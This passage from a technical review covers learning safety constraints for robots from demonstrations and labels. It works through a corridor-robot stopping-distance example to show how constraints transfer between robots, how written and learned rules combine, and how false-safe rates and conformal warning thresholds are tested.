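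Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state, but many different tasks together can cover most of them. Qadri and colleagues used about 200 start and goal pairs for each of their two simulated cars. The learned constraints resembled the inevitable-failure sets the researchers had computed directly, with errors where demonstrations were sparse.

Yang and Sibai (2025) applied the theorem in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. People find it hard to label whether a robot can still stop, so they inferred a constraint from demonstrations, used it to label simulated runs, and trained a safety filter on those labels. On four simulated systems, including a quadrotor and an inverted pendulum, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the same runs with the true labels. The method assumes that the demonstrator departs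 from a known way of driving only for safety. If an operator detours for another reason, the method may mark the harmless states along the usual route as unsafe.

### A robot with different brakes

Suppose the company buys a second robot whose brakes slow it only half as fast, so it needs 2.04 m to stop from 2 m/s. At that speed, a constraint learned from the first robot gives a false safe at every gap between 1.02 and 2.04 m. If the company installs the constraint as a check that blocks forbidden states, the robot may drive at 2 m/s to a gap of 1.1 m before the check intervenes. It then hits the person at about 1.4 m/s.

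Retraining the second robot under the old constraint, with a budget of zero, corrects the error. From 1.5 m at 2 m/s, the robot cannot avoid entering the forbidden region before it collides, so it has to brake earlier. It must start braking by 2.04 m, which is exactly the correct distance.

Qadri and colleagues' assumptions don't support their conclusion that moving a constraint to a less agile machine makes that machine too cautious. They assume that if the agile machine cannot avoid failure from a given state, the less agile one cannot either. A route that is safe for the less agile machine therefore never enters the region the constraint forbids, so the constraint cannot rule it out.

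A constraint made for one robot can be too strict for another that stops in a shorter distance. Suppose a new robot's tyres have twice the grip of the original's, so it can stop from 2 m/s in 0.51 m. The old constraint still forbids every gap below 1.02 m at that speed, and retraining cannot make those gaps permitted.

The same reasoning applies to state labels, where the result depends on which question the labellers answered. The table shows the smallest gap at which each robot may drive at 2 m/s after retraining on labels collected with the first robot, with a budget of zero.

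| Question for the labeller | Weaker brakes (needs 2.04 m) | Better tyres (needs 0.51 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Has it hit someone? | 2.04 m | 0.51 m |
| Can it still stop? | 2.04 m | 1.02 m, which is too cautious |

Labels for contact carry over because what counts as touching a person doesn't depend on the brakes. Each new robot learns its own stopping distance during training. But the sensor reading at contact can depend on the robot's shape. If the new robot's front extends 20 cm further beyond its distance sensor, it touches people at a reading that was safe for the old one. Without retraining, neither set of labels protects people from the robot with weaker brakes.

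Qadri and colleagues suggest two ways to make a learned constraint less dependent on one machine. The first is to collect demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbid only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For the three corridor robots at 2 m/s, the boundary would be the smallest of the three distances, 0.51 m. This is closer to contact, but it is still the most agile robot's limit, so the result approximates the failure set only if one of the machines can stop almost instantly. The second is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the machine. For instance, if the input were each robot's measured stopping distance divided by the gap, the boundary would be 1 for all three, but someone would still have to measure how each robot brakes.

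### From the Point to the Doggo

Chirra and colleagues used RLSF, their method for learning costs from safety labels, to learn a cost with the Point, a simple simulated robot. They then used that cost to train the four-legged Doggo without collecting new labels. To make this transfer possible, they left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost function's inputs and kept only the sensor readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles. They compared this Doggo with one trained on the true cost, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier for both.

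| Task for the Doggo | Measure | True cost | Cost learned with the Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps with a violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal, budget 40 | Reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal, budget 40 | Cost | 40.9 | 37.3 |

The transferred cost kept the Doggo about as safe as the true cost did, but the robot earned roughly a quarter less reward on Circle and a sixth less on Goal. These are averages over three runs, and the differences in cost on Goal are well within the variation between runs.

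The test covers the easier kind of transfer. In both tasks, the true cost marks harm that has already happened, such as crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, so the cost doesn't depend on how quickly the robot can stop. A constraint based on stopping distance would fail if it left out speed, because the robot needs a larger gap at 2 m/s than at 1 m/s. The Doggo also barely did the Goal task under either cost, earning 1.45 with the true cost compared with the Point's 26.2. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a learned cost remains accurate for a capable new robot that explores widely.

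### New tasks for the same robot

A constraint can also fail to carry over to a new task because it forbids safe states that the old task didn't require. If every demonstrated delivery goes to a room on the left, the robot never enters the right half of the corridor. An algorithm that accounts for this by forbidding the right half also prevents deliveries to the rooms on that side.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, address this by learning one constraint from several tasks. Each task has its own known reward, but the dangers are the same. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

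1. For each task, train a policy that maximises the task's reward under the current constraint.
2. Pool the behaviour from all the tasks. Choose a new constraint that gives the trained policies the highest cost compared with the demonstrators, among constraints that the demonstrators satisfy.

When deliveries go to both sides of the corridor, the demonstrators between them use both halves, so forbidding either half would penalise some of their driving. Driving fast towards people still has a high cost, because the trained policies do it and no demonstrator does.

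In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze and incurred a cost for walking through walls. From one task's data, the algorithm learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With data from all ten, it recovered most of the real walls. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then averaging them or taking the highest cost didn't work, because each constraint contained its own imaginary walls, so the algorithm has to learn a single constraint from the pooled demonstrations.

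The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. In the analysis by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, identifying the exact constraint everywhere takes as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must hold each of them back. With 20 speeds, 30 gaps and 3 actions, the corridor would require 1,800 demonstrators. Being safe on average on new tasks from the same source as the old ones requires far fewer tasks. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints under consideration, although it also grows with the square of the episode length. The result does not cover new kinds of task, such as delivering to an outdoor loading bay.

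If nobody knows what the demonstrators wanted, there is a more cautious option. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe each demonstrated policy by its average totals for a list of features, and permit any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

> totals = w₁ × totals of demonstrator 1 + … + w_k × totals of demonstrator k

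The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If every true cost is a weighted sum of the features, every policy this rule permits is safe, because an average of totals within the budget is also within the budget.

For the corridor robot, the features might be the number of steps spent driving fast near people and the number spent close to a wall. Suppose three safe demonstrators average (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6) per delivery. A policy that averages (2, 3) is permitted because that is the midpoint of the last two. A policy that averages (3, 3) is not permitted, because it would be safe if the true constraint were a separate limit on each feature but unsafe if the two features shared a single budget, and the demonstrations fit both possibilities. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

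Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that mixing old behaviour can make an agent perform very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues show that the loss shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but only if the demonstrators are close to optimal and their goals are drawn from the same range as the new one. In their driving example, recordings of cars turning left and right provide the constraints for a car that has to go straight. How well either method works therefore depends mainly on the variety of the demonstrations.

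### Learning without unsafe examples

Inverse constraint learning often has to let an agent break the constraint while it searches for profitable behaviour that the demonstrator avoided. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, move this search into a learned model. Their method, CF-KKT, works as follows:

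1. Train a model of the robot's dynamics on safe demonstrations.
2. Take short stretches of the demonstrations and use the model to predict what would have happened with slightly different actions.
3. Keep the alternatives that would have earned more than the demonstrator did, counting the estimated reward after the stretch ends.
4. Train the constraint to mark these alternatives as unsafe and the demonstrations as safe. An extra term in the loss favours constraints under which the demonstrator's actions are close to optimal.

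Suppose an operator slows the corridor robot from 2 to 1 m/s near a person, and the model predicts that staying at 2 m/s would have delivered the parcel sooner. If the operator was driving as well as the constraint allows, the faster alternative must violate the constraint somewhere. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a perfect model and a perfect demonstrator.

CF-KKT was first tested in four simple mazes with hidden obstacles. Its score was the area shared by the predicted and real unsafe regions divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the CF-KKT constraint had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than agents trained with ICSDICE. In BlockedAnt, for example, violations fell from 82 to 15 per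 1,000 steps, and the reward rose slightly. On three of the five tasks, the safer agents received less reward.

The method never needs a real accident, but its model has to be right about actions that nobody took, and the designer has to know the whole reward. The demonstrations may not provide either. If the operator slows down to read a notice board, driving faster would have earned more under the specified reward, so the method treats the slowdown as evidence that driving fast past notice boards is dangerous.

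Zhang and colleagues also tested a case in which the designer knows the form of the constraint and is missing only one number. From a single demonstration, they estimated the position of the forbidden line for a running robot as −2.98, close to the true position of −3. For BlockedAnt, where the true position was also −3, they estimated −2.05, probably because that demonstration was further from optimal. Knowing the form of the constraint reduces the data required, as it did with k in the corridor, but the accuracy of the estimate still depends on whether the demonstrator acted optimally, as the method assumes.

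### Where a formula stays right

The stopping-distance rule covers new speeds without labels, but other changes can make it fail. The table compares it with a classifier that uses the same two inputs, speed and gap, and was trained on labels answering "Can it still stop?"

| Change | Stopping-distance rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes are half as strong | Correct once someone changes one number | Needs retraining of the policy or new labels |
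| The floor slopes down by 5° | Permits 1.02 m at 2 m/s, but the robot needs 1.82 m | Makes the same mistake |
| The robot reaches a staircase | Assigns no cost | Assigns no cost |

On the slope, gravity cancels almost half of the braking force. The formula has no term for this, so it still gives 1.02 m, the correct distance for a level floor. The staircase poses a different kind of harm, unrelated to speed or the distance to a person.

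A formula also gives no warning when it is used outside the conditions it was written for, because there is no second formula to compare it with. An ensemble of classifiers can give a warning when its members disagree, but only about differences that appear in its inputs. If the inputs are only speed and gap, the slope is indistinguishable from the level corridor. If they include a tilt reading, the classifiers may disagree at 5°, and the robot can slow down until someone has labelled a few stops on the slope. A designer who thinks of slopes in advance can get the same protection by stating that the formula holds only on level floors and having the robot stop when the sensor shows a slope.

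## Combining written rules with learned constraints

A written rule can stay correct at new speeds but misses dangers its designer didn't think of. A learned constraint can detect some of those dangers but is unreliable where there are few labels. Designers can combine the two in at least four ways.

| Design | What the designer writes | What the data supply | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers | The form of the rule | The numbers in it | The designer knows the physics but not the constants |
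| Readable learned rule | A list of variables | The whole rule | There are good demonstrations, and someone has to review the result |
| Written minimum | A complete rule | Extra prohibitions | The designer understands one danger well and others poorly |
| Label-guided revision | A complete rule | Cases that it misjudges | A rule is already in use, and someone can maintain it |

### Fitting the numbers in a written rule

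Signal temporal logic is a formal language for describing how measured quantities may change over time. For the corridor robot, a designer could write

> G(gap > k·v²)

where G means "always", v is the speed and k is a number still to be found. The formula requires the gap to exceed k·v² at every moment of a delivery. Other operators express "eventually" and "until". A formula with unknown numbers is called a *template*.

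Once k is set, the formula scores each run by its *robustness*, which here is the smallest value of gap − k·v² during the run. Suppose k is 0.255 and the robot passes one person at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.5 m and another at 1 m/s with a gap of 0.4 m. The margins are 0.48 m and 0.145 m, so the run scores 0.145. A negative score means the run broke the rule.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, fit the numbers in a template while the policy trains:

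1. Start with 10 safe and 10 unsafe runs.
2. Search for the numbers that give the lowest average of two error rates, the share of safe runs that the formula rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts.
3. Train a policy with a Lagrangian method and a budget of zero. Each step that breaks the formula costs 1.
4. Label 50 runs of the new policy and add them to the data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until enough of the new runs are safe (90%, or 75% for the hardest task).

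They tested this on three simulated tasks. The arrows in the table point from an agent that had the true rule to one that used the fitted rule.

| Task | Numbers to fit | Labelled runs | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle: stay between two boundaries | 2 | About 470 | 54.9 → 57.0 | 1.4 → 8.4 |
| Goal: avoid eight round hazards | 16 | About 870 | 11.5 → 16.5 | 4.9 → 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah: run below a speed limit | 1 | About 320 | 2,676 → 2,115 | 1.7 → 0.6 |

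Without any constraint, the costs were 390, 49 and 958, so the fitted rules prevented most violations on Circle and HalfCheetah but only half on Goal. The Goal template already included the number of hazards and their radius of 0.4, leaving only their positions to fit, but the fitted centres were still 0.03 to 0.6 away from the true ones.

On Circle, one fitted boundary was 0.27 too strict and the other was 0.06 too loose. The strict boundary could easily go uncorrected because the loop ends once most runs are safe, even if the agent is avoiding harmless states.

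A script with access to the true rule supplied all the labels. All three rules have the form "never enter this region", so the experiments don't show whether the method can learn rules about order or timing.

Yifru and Baheri always used the correct template. More labels can't correct a wrong template, such as the proportional rule gap > c·v from the previous section, but labels at several speeds can show that it is wrong, because no single c fits them all. On a wet floor, the value of c that is right at 2 m/s gives twice the necessary gap at 1 m/s, and at 3 m/s it gives only 1.53 m when the robot needs 2.29 m.

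*Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a forerunner of this method, searches for the whole formula with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. This requires no template, but leaves far more formulas to search.

### One k for two floors

With the correct template, k is the stopping distance divided by the square of the speed. The distances from 2 m/s give

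> k (dry) = 0.34 / 2² = 0.085
>
> k (wet) = 1.02 / 2² = 0.255

Fitting k can also capture effects that the simple physics leaves out. The robot's weight cancels out of the stopping-distance formula, but MiR's *test braking distance*, a set of instructions for mobile robots, lists heavier payloads as a cause of longer braking distances. Fitting k to a loaded robot includes this effect, but the value fitted to an empty robot is too low for a full load.

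As with friction, no single k is right for both wet and dry floors. Suppose again that 20% of floors are wet. Labellers who can see the floor answer "Can it still stop?" for moments when it is moving at 2 m/s, with gaps spread evenly from 0 to 2 m. For gaps between 0.34 and 1.02 m, 20% of the labels are "unsafe".

| Fitted k | Boundary at 2 m/s | Mistake on dry floors | Mistake on wet floors |
|---|---|---|---|
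| 0.085 | 0.34 m | None | Permits 0.34–1.02 m |
| 0.119, the average over all floors | 0.48 m | Forbids 0.34–0.48 m | Permits 0.48–1.02 m |
| 0.255 | 1.02 m | Forbids 0.34–1.02 m | None |

Minimising the number of wrong answers gives 0.085 because most labels in the disputed range are "safe". On a wet floor, a robot that starts braking at 0.34 m hits the person at about 1.6 m/s.

The averaged error rate in step 2 gives a stranger result, because it depends on labels outside the disputed range. It forbids that range only if "unsafe" labels are more common there than in the data as a whole. Here, 24% of all labels are "unsafe", so k is again 0.085. If the labellers add moments with gaps from 2 to 3 m, all of them obviously safe, the overall share drops to 16% and k rises to 0.255, even though the floors and the labels in the disputed range are the same.

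If a moisture sensor is available, the designer can write one condition for each floor and fit two constants. Otherwise, the designer has to choose k by weighing collisions against delays, as with any ambiguous state. When collisions are serious, this gives k = 0.255.

Labels for whole runs, which Yifru and Baheri use, can leave k even less certain. If every unsafe run ends in a collision, any positive k classifies those runs correctly, because the gap reaches zero while the robot is still moving. The safe runs only set an upper limit on k, so a value close to zero fits every label but gives the robot almost no warning.

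### Learned rules that people can read

If the designer doesn't know the form of the rule, an algorithm can search for a rule that people can read. For example, a one-class decision tree can learn one from safe demonstrations alone. It splits the range of one variable at a time, around the values that occur in the demonstrations, until it has enclosed the demonstrated states in a set of boxes. The rule forbids everything outside the boxes.

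Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, turn such a rule into a cost of 0 inside the boxes and 1 outside. The raw rule is long because it also forbids places that the demonstrators had no reason to visit. To shorten it, the method counts how often the agent breaks each clause during training and deletes those rarely broken. In a small navigation example, this leaves only one of six clauses. The idea is that an agent seeking reward will keep breaking the real constraints. But if the training task offers no reward for entering a dangerous area, the method also deletes the clause that forbids it, so someone should check the deleted clauses before using the rule for a new task.

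Boxes fit the corridor robot's stopping distance badly. Suppose one box covers speeds from 1 to 2 m/s on a wet floor. It has to include the 0.3 m gaps that demonstrators safely used at 1 m/s, so it also permits 0.3 m at 2 m/s. A deeper tree has narrower boxes, so these errors are smaller. But Baert and colleagues found that deeper trees also forbid more, and they warn that such trees can rule out harmless states that never appeared in the demonstrations.

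The paper also argues that the boxes form a convex set, but a set of boxes need not be convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the two boxes in the paper's own navigation example form an L, which does not. Convexity would connect the method to the safety guarantee of Lindner and colleagues, which relies on averages of safe behaviour being safe.

On simulated Goal and Push tasks, agents trained with the learned rules came close to the reward and true cost of the agents that supplied the demonstrations. The rules transferred poorly between tasks. On Goal, the Point robot earned a reward of 0.5 with rules learned on Push, compared with 13.9 with rules learned on Goal. On Push, its cost rose from 26.2 with rules learned on Push to 54.5 with rules learned on Goal.

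Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of drivers on German motorways. The resulting agents crashed and left the road less often than agents trained with hand-designed penalties for both. Because the rules are readable, their oddities are easy to find. One clause, which the researchers call debatable, pushes the car out of the right lane when the lane to its left is clear. Another forbids driving below 20.67 m/s (about 74 km/h), so slowing down for a traffic jam would count as a violation.

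A decision tree judges one moment at a time, so it can't express a rule such as "avoid blue areas until you have reached a green one". Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn such rules from demonstrations, without a template. ILCL stands for "inverse logic-constraint learning", and it alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm builds formulas from comparisons and words such as "always", "next" and "until". It looks for a short formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many runs of the earlier policies as possible break.
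2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can under that formula. The policy also receives a record of its progress through the formula, such as whether it has reached a green area yet.

After four or five rounds, the method keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator. In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red areas at all times and more than 0.25 from blue ones until coming within 0.08 of a green one. One learned formula had the same meaning, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

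Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with three methods that learn a numeric cost for each state and action, and with two that imitate the demonstrator. They counted a run as a violation if it broke the true rule at any point.

| Environment | ILCL | Numeric constraint learners |
|---|---|---|
| Seen during learning | Lowest rate on all four tasks, and at most 32.5% on the navigation task above | Higher on every task |
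| Unseen | Lowest rate on all four tasks, but 63.3% on inserting a peg into a tilted hole | Above 85.9% on every task |

All four tasks depend on the order of events, and the numeric learners had no memory. The comparison therefore shows the value of memory at least as much as the value of readable formulas. A numeric method with memory, such as Low and Kumar's, would have been a stronger baseline.

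The 63.3% also combines errors in the formula with failures of the policy to obey it. To separate them, Cho and colleagues took one learned formula per task and tested only runs that satisfied it. On average, 7.8% of these runs broke the true rule, and 11.2% did on the peg task. Much of the problem on the peg task was therefore probably in training the policy, which a better formula wouldn't fix.

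### A written minimum with a learned addition

A designer who trusts a written rule but suspects that it is incomplete can keep it and add a learned constraint. The robot may then enter a state only if both permit it:

> combined cost = max(written cost, learned cost)

with each cost either 0 or 1. Every state that the combination permits is one that the written rule permits too. If such a state is dangerous, it was already a false safe under the written rule, so the learned part cannot create a new one, however bad its labels are.

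The corridor robot could combine a written minimum, gap > 0.255·v², with a classifier that also receives the person's walking speed. The table shows how the two might work together on a wet floor.

| Situation | Dangerous? | Written rule | Classifier | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s, gap 1.5 m, faster than any labelled example | Yes | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| 1 m/s, gap 0.5 m, person approaching at 1.4 m/s | Yes | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
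| 1 m/s, gap 0.5 m, person standing behind a glass door | No | Permits | Forbids | Forbids (false unsafe) |
| 2 m/s, gap 1.2 m, brakes act after 0.2 s | Yes | Permits | Permits | Permits (false safe) |

The guarantee applies to individual states and doesn't cover how often the robot visits them. Suppose the classifier wrongly forbids the main corridor, and the only other route goes over a ramp where the written rule's braking distance is too short. The robot now uses the ramp on every delivery, so adding the classifier has made it less safe, even though no additional unsafe states are marked as safe.

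The combined cost is never below the written cost, so a policy that keeps the combined cost within a budget also keeps the written cost within it. But if the designer raises the shared budget to allow for the classifier's false alarms, the written cost can exceed the original budget. The designer can avoid this by setting separate budgets for the written and learned costs.

When a state is forbidden if either constraint forbids it, the combination keeps the errors of both. If each constraint wrongly forbids 5% of harmless states, together they forbid between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. Even a few more forbidden states can block the last route. Suppose a corridor is 2 m wide, and the written rule keeps the robot out of the 0.9 m nearest the left wall, where the doors are. The learned classifier forbids the 1.2 m nearest the right wall, because the robot is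 rarely there in the training recordings. Each constraint alone leaves a path, but together they cover the full width of the corridor, so the robot can't get through.

The same can happen to actions. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls constraints compatible in a state if a single action satisfies all of them. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle between two walls, where one constraint for each wall can leave no action the vehicle can carry out. It recommends first checking whether the vehicle could still avoid the walls. If it could, the constraints are too strict and need adjusting. If it couldn't, the mistake came earlier, when the constraints permitted a state from which a collision was unavoidable. In either case, the corridor robot needs a fallback, such as braking, for when no action is permitted.

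Adding constraints gradually can limit how often safe behaviour is marked unsafe. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a known model of the task and adds one constraint at a time, stopping when another would hardly improve the match between expected and demonstrated behaviour. In its tests, the method added more wrong constraints when the required improvement was smaller, and fewer when it had more demonstrations.

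### Using labels to revise a written rule

The designer can also use labels only to find mistakes in the written rule, without making the labels part of the cost function. The designer runs the rule on labelled examples, looks at every case where the rule and the label disagree, and rewrites the rule.

Suppose the corridor robot's rule is gap > 0.085·v², and labellers mark 40 of the moments it permits as unsafe. If 30 of those moments show wet floors, the designer can raise the coefficient above 0.085 or add a moisture sensor. If the other 10 show people walking towards the robot, the rule needs a term for their speed.

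*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates this for software agents and household robots controlled by language models. Its rules consist of yes-or-no conditions such as "near a danger zone" or "carrying liquid". The program collects the unsafe runs that a rule misses and the safe runs that it flags, and looks for the simplest combination of conditions that separates them. It then tries edits to the rule, such as adding an exception or an alternative condition, and keeps the one that works best on all the labelled runs.

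An expert's rule for a simulated household robot missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs and raised no false alarms. The revised rule missed 3 and raised 4 false alarms. Those 52 were all the unsafe runs in the collection, so they apparently include runs that the program had used to revise the rule. In a separate test on new runs, a revised rule caught 89% of the unsafe ones, and 80% of its alarms were correct. If no edit resolves a disagreement, Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule lacks a condition, as with the wet and dry floors, where no choice of k resolves the conflict.

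Revising a written rule, unlike adding a learned constraint, can cause more unsafe behaviour to be classified as safe, because every exception permits something that the old rule blocked. In one of the paper's examples, a rule that blocks network access gains an exception for package managers, programs that install software. An attack through a package manager would get past the revised rule.

A rule rewritten to match every label can also gain limits that nothing in its specification justifies. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, asked eight language models, since superseded, to rewrite a driving rule that misclassified 27 of 198 simulated runs. Every rewritten rule matched all 198 runs, but some contained such limits. In one case, "greater than 0" became "between 0 and 8". The models had seen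 evidence from these same runs, so the perfect score is little indication of how the rules would perform on new ones, and any revised rule needs a test on fresh examples.

When a revision rests on only a few examples, each has to be correct, because the others are too few to outweigh a mistake. In *CEDAR* (2026), an agent in the game Minecraft learned rules such as "sleep at night" from four to eight human corrections each, all from one person. The paper warns that a single wrong correction can produce the wrong rule. A second person should therefore check every disagreement before anyone changes the rule.

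## Checking a constraint before relying on it

Hand-written and learned cost functions need the same tests, because training uses only the numbers they produce. Testing either kind involves collecting situations with known answers, running the cost function on them and counting the mistakes. The situations must be *held out*, which means they were not used to fit the classifier, choose a constant or revise the rule.

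The answers should also come from a better source than the original labels or measurements, which may contain the same mistakes as the constraint. A tester can drive the corridor robot at a padded dummy, brake fully at a chosen distance and see whether the robot hits it. If it does, the state in which braking began was dangerous.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 states from wet corridors, of which 100 are dangerous. The dangerous ones are all at 2 m/s, with gaps spread evenly from 0 to 1.02 m. The table gives invented results for three constraints.

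| Constraint | Dangerous states permitted | Harmless states forbidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.0% |
| Stopping-distance rule with dry-floor friction | 67 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.3% |
| Classifier | 2 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97.0% |

The classifier has the lowest accuracy but is by far the safest. Accuracy is a poor measure of safety here because 99% of the states are harmless, so mistakes on the dangerous ones hardly affect it.

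The *false-safe rate*, the share of dangerous states that the constraint permits, is the more useful figure. Here the rates are 100%, 67% and 2%. A designer should check this rate first, because agents tend to learn to exploit such errors even when they are rare.

The next check is the share of harmless states that the constraint forbids, since a constraint can reach a false-safe rate of zero by forbidding everything. The classifier forbids 3% of harmless states, which would push the measured cost of a delivery far over the budget, so the classifier needs more work too.

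### How many dangerous examples to test

If the true false-safe rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n independent dangerous examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

No misses in 300 examples therefore puts the false-safe rate below about 1%. Medical researchers use this approximation, called the rule of three, for side effects that nobody in a drug trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also warns that seeing no side effects doesn't prove a drug harmless, and tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the trial looked for them.

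Each miss raises the number of examples required.

| Misses found | Dangerous examples needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester has to fix the number of examples in advance. Adding more after every miss until the total is high enough gives a bad constraint several chances to pass.

The examples also have to be independent. An approach to the dummy at 2 m/s contains about six dangerous frames, all with the same floor, load and lighting. Fifty approaches give 300 frames, but they may count as little more than 50 independent examples, which would put the limit at 6%.

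Testing on examples far from the boundary can make a constraint look more accurate than it is. If a classifier puts the boundary at 0.96 m instead of 1.02 m, it will pass every test at gaps below 0.9 m. If 300 test gaps were spread evenly up to 1.02 m, about 18 would expose the error.

A constraint can also do well overall but poorly on one kind of danger. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which is about drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups. If 240 of the 300 examples involve people standing still and 60 involve people walking towards the robot, a perfect score limits the miss rate to about 1.3% for the first group and 5% for the second.

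Testing several constraints and keeping the best one also weakens the test result. A constraint with a true false-safe rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss. If a designer tries ten such constraints on separate examples, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) describes the same bias in choosing among policies, where picking the most ambitious policy that looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. The designer should therefore test the chosen constraint again on fresh examples.

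### Setting a warning threshold from stopped runs

Few projects start with 300 dangerous examples. Feldman and colleagues show how to get a weaker guarantee from a couple of dozen, using conformal prediction. The method works as follows:

1. Show a person runs of the policy. The person stops each run when it becomes unsafe, and the program stores the state at that moment, called an *error state*.
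2. For each error state, calculate a score, the distance to the nearest other error state.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate ε, take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In new runs, give a warning whenever the robot's state is within the threshold distance of any stored error state.

If a new run of the same policy becomes unsafe, the system misses it with probability at most ε. This is because the old and new error states come from the same source, so the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank among the old ones' scores.

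With 19 error states and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. A new error state then has at least an 18 in 20 chance of falling inside the warning region. With nine error states, the threshold is the largest score. With eight, the calculation gives 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. The warning region must then cover the whole state space to keep the guarantee, which makes it useless as a warning. A permitted miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 error states.

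Many conformal methods need one set of examples to define the region and another to set the threshold. Feldman and colleagues prove that the same error states can be used for both, which matters when so few error states are available.

The 10% is an average over all sets of 19 error states that someone might have collected, so the miss rate for a particular set can be higher. In the related method with a separate calibration set, 19 error states leave about an 8% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 20%. The 300-example test is stricter because it limits the miss rate of the one constraint the robot will use.

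The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, but a poor one causes many false alarms. To reduce them, the researchers subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest error state. The guarantee covers only what the watcher would have stopped. If the watcher doesn't notice wet floors, the warning system will miss them too, even while meeting its guaranteed rate.

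### The quadcopter tests

Feldman's group first tested the warnings on the simulated flights through a gate. They compressed each camera image to 400 numbers, fitted the system to 30 of the 45 stopped flights and 100 safe ones, and tested it on the rest. Over 20 random splits, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen level for every compression method. The methods differed in how often they raised false alarms, and a simple statistical method raised fewer than a neural network.

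In another simulation, a quadcopter crossed a room with obstacles that its controller didn't know about, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. The researchers collected 25 error states, set the permitted miss rate to 10% and compared several ways of using the result.

| Change to the controller | Flights that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| If the planned path enters the warning region, steer towards a recorded safe flight | 14% |
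| Forbid the warning region at all times | 32% |
| Penalise entering the warning region | 30% |
| Switch to a recovery policy when a learned risk estimate is high | 50% |

Each figure for a modified controller comes from 50 flights. Forbidding the region worked much less well than using it as an alarm, because forbidding it changed where the quadcopter flew. The new collisions happened near the corners of obstacles, outside the region defined by the old collisions. With the alarm, the original controller flies the quadcopter until a warning occurs, so the calibration still applies up to that point.

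For a test with a real quadcopter, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for example when the quadcopter flew under a table or through a ladder. The group then chose ε with a simple bound:

> P(unsafe without a warning) ≤ ε × P(unsafe)

To keep unsafe flights to at most 5%, ε was set to 0.05/0.52, or 9.6%. This assumes the backup manoeuvre always succeeds, which the theory doesn't guarantee. In 30 real flights between two starting points and three goals, the quadcopter flew higher over the table and stopped going through the ladder. It occasionally entered the warning region, perhaps because it handled differently from the simulated one. Thirty flights are too few to confirm the 5% target, since even if all of them were safe, they would only show that the unsafe rate is below about 10%.

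### When the policy changes

The guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the data. This seriously limits its use in reinforcement learning, where the constraint is meant for training a different policy. The simplest remedy is to collect new stops after each round of training and recalculate the threshold.

That leaves the first runs of each new policy without a guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) covers them by adding a margin to the threshold before deployment:

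> new threshold = old threshold + sensitivity × size of the policy change

Here the sensitivity is an upper bound on how much a given change in the policy can raise the scores. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin. Both methods need a reliable bound. Without one, the designer has to make small policy changes and recalibrate often.

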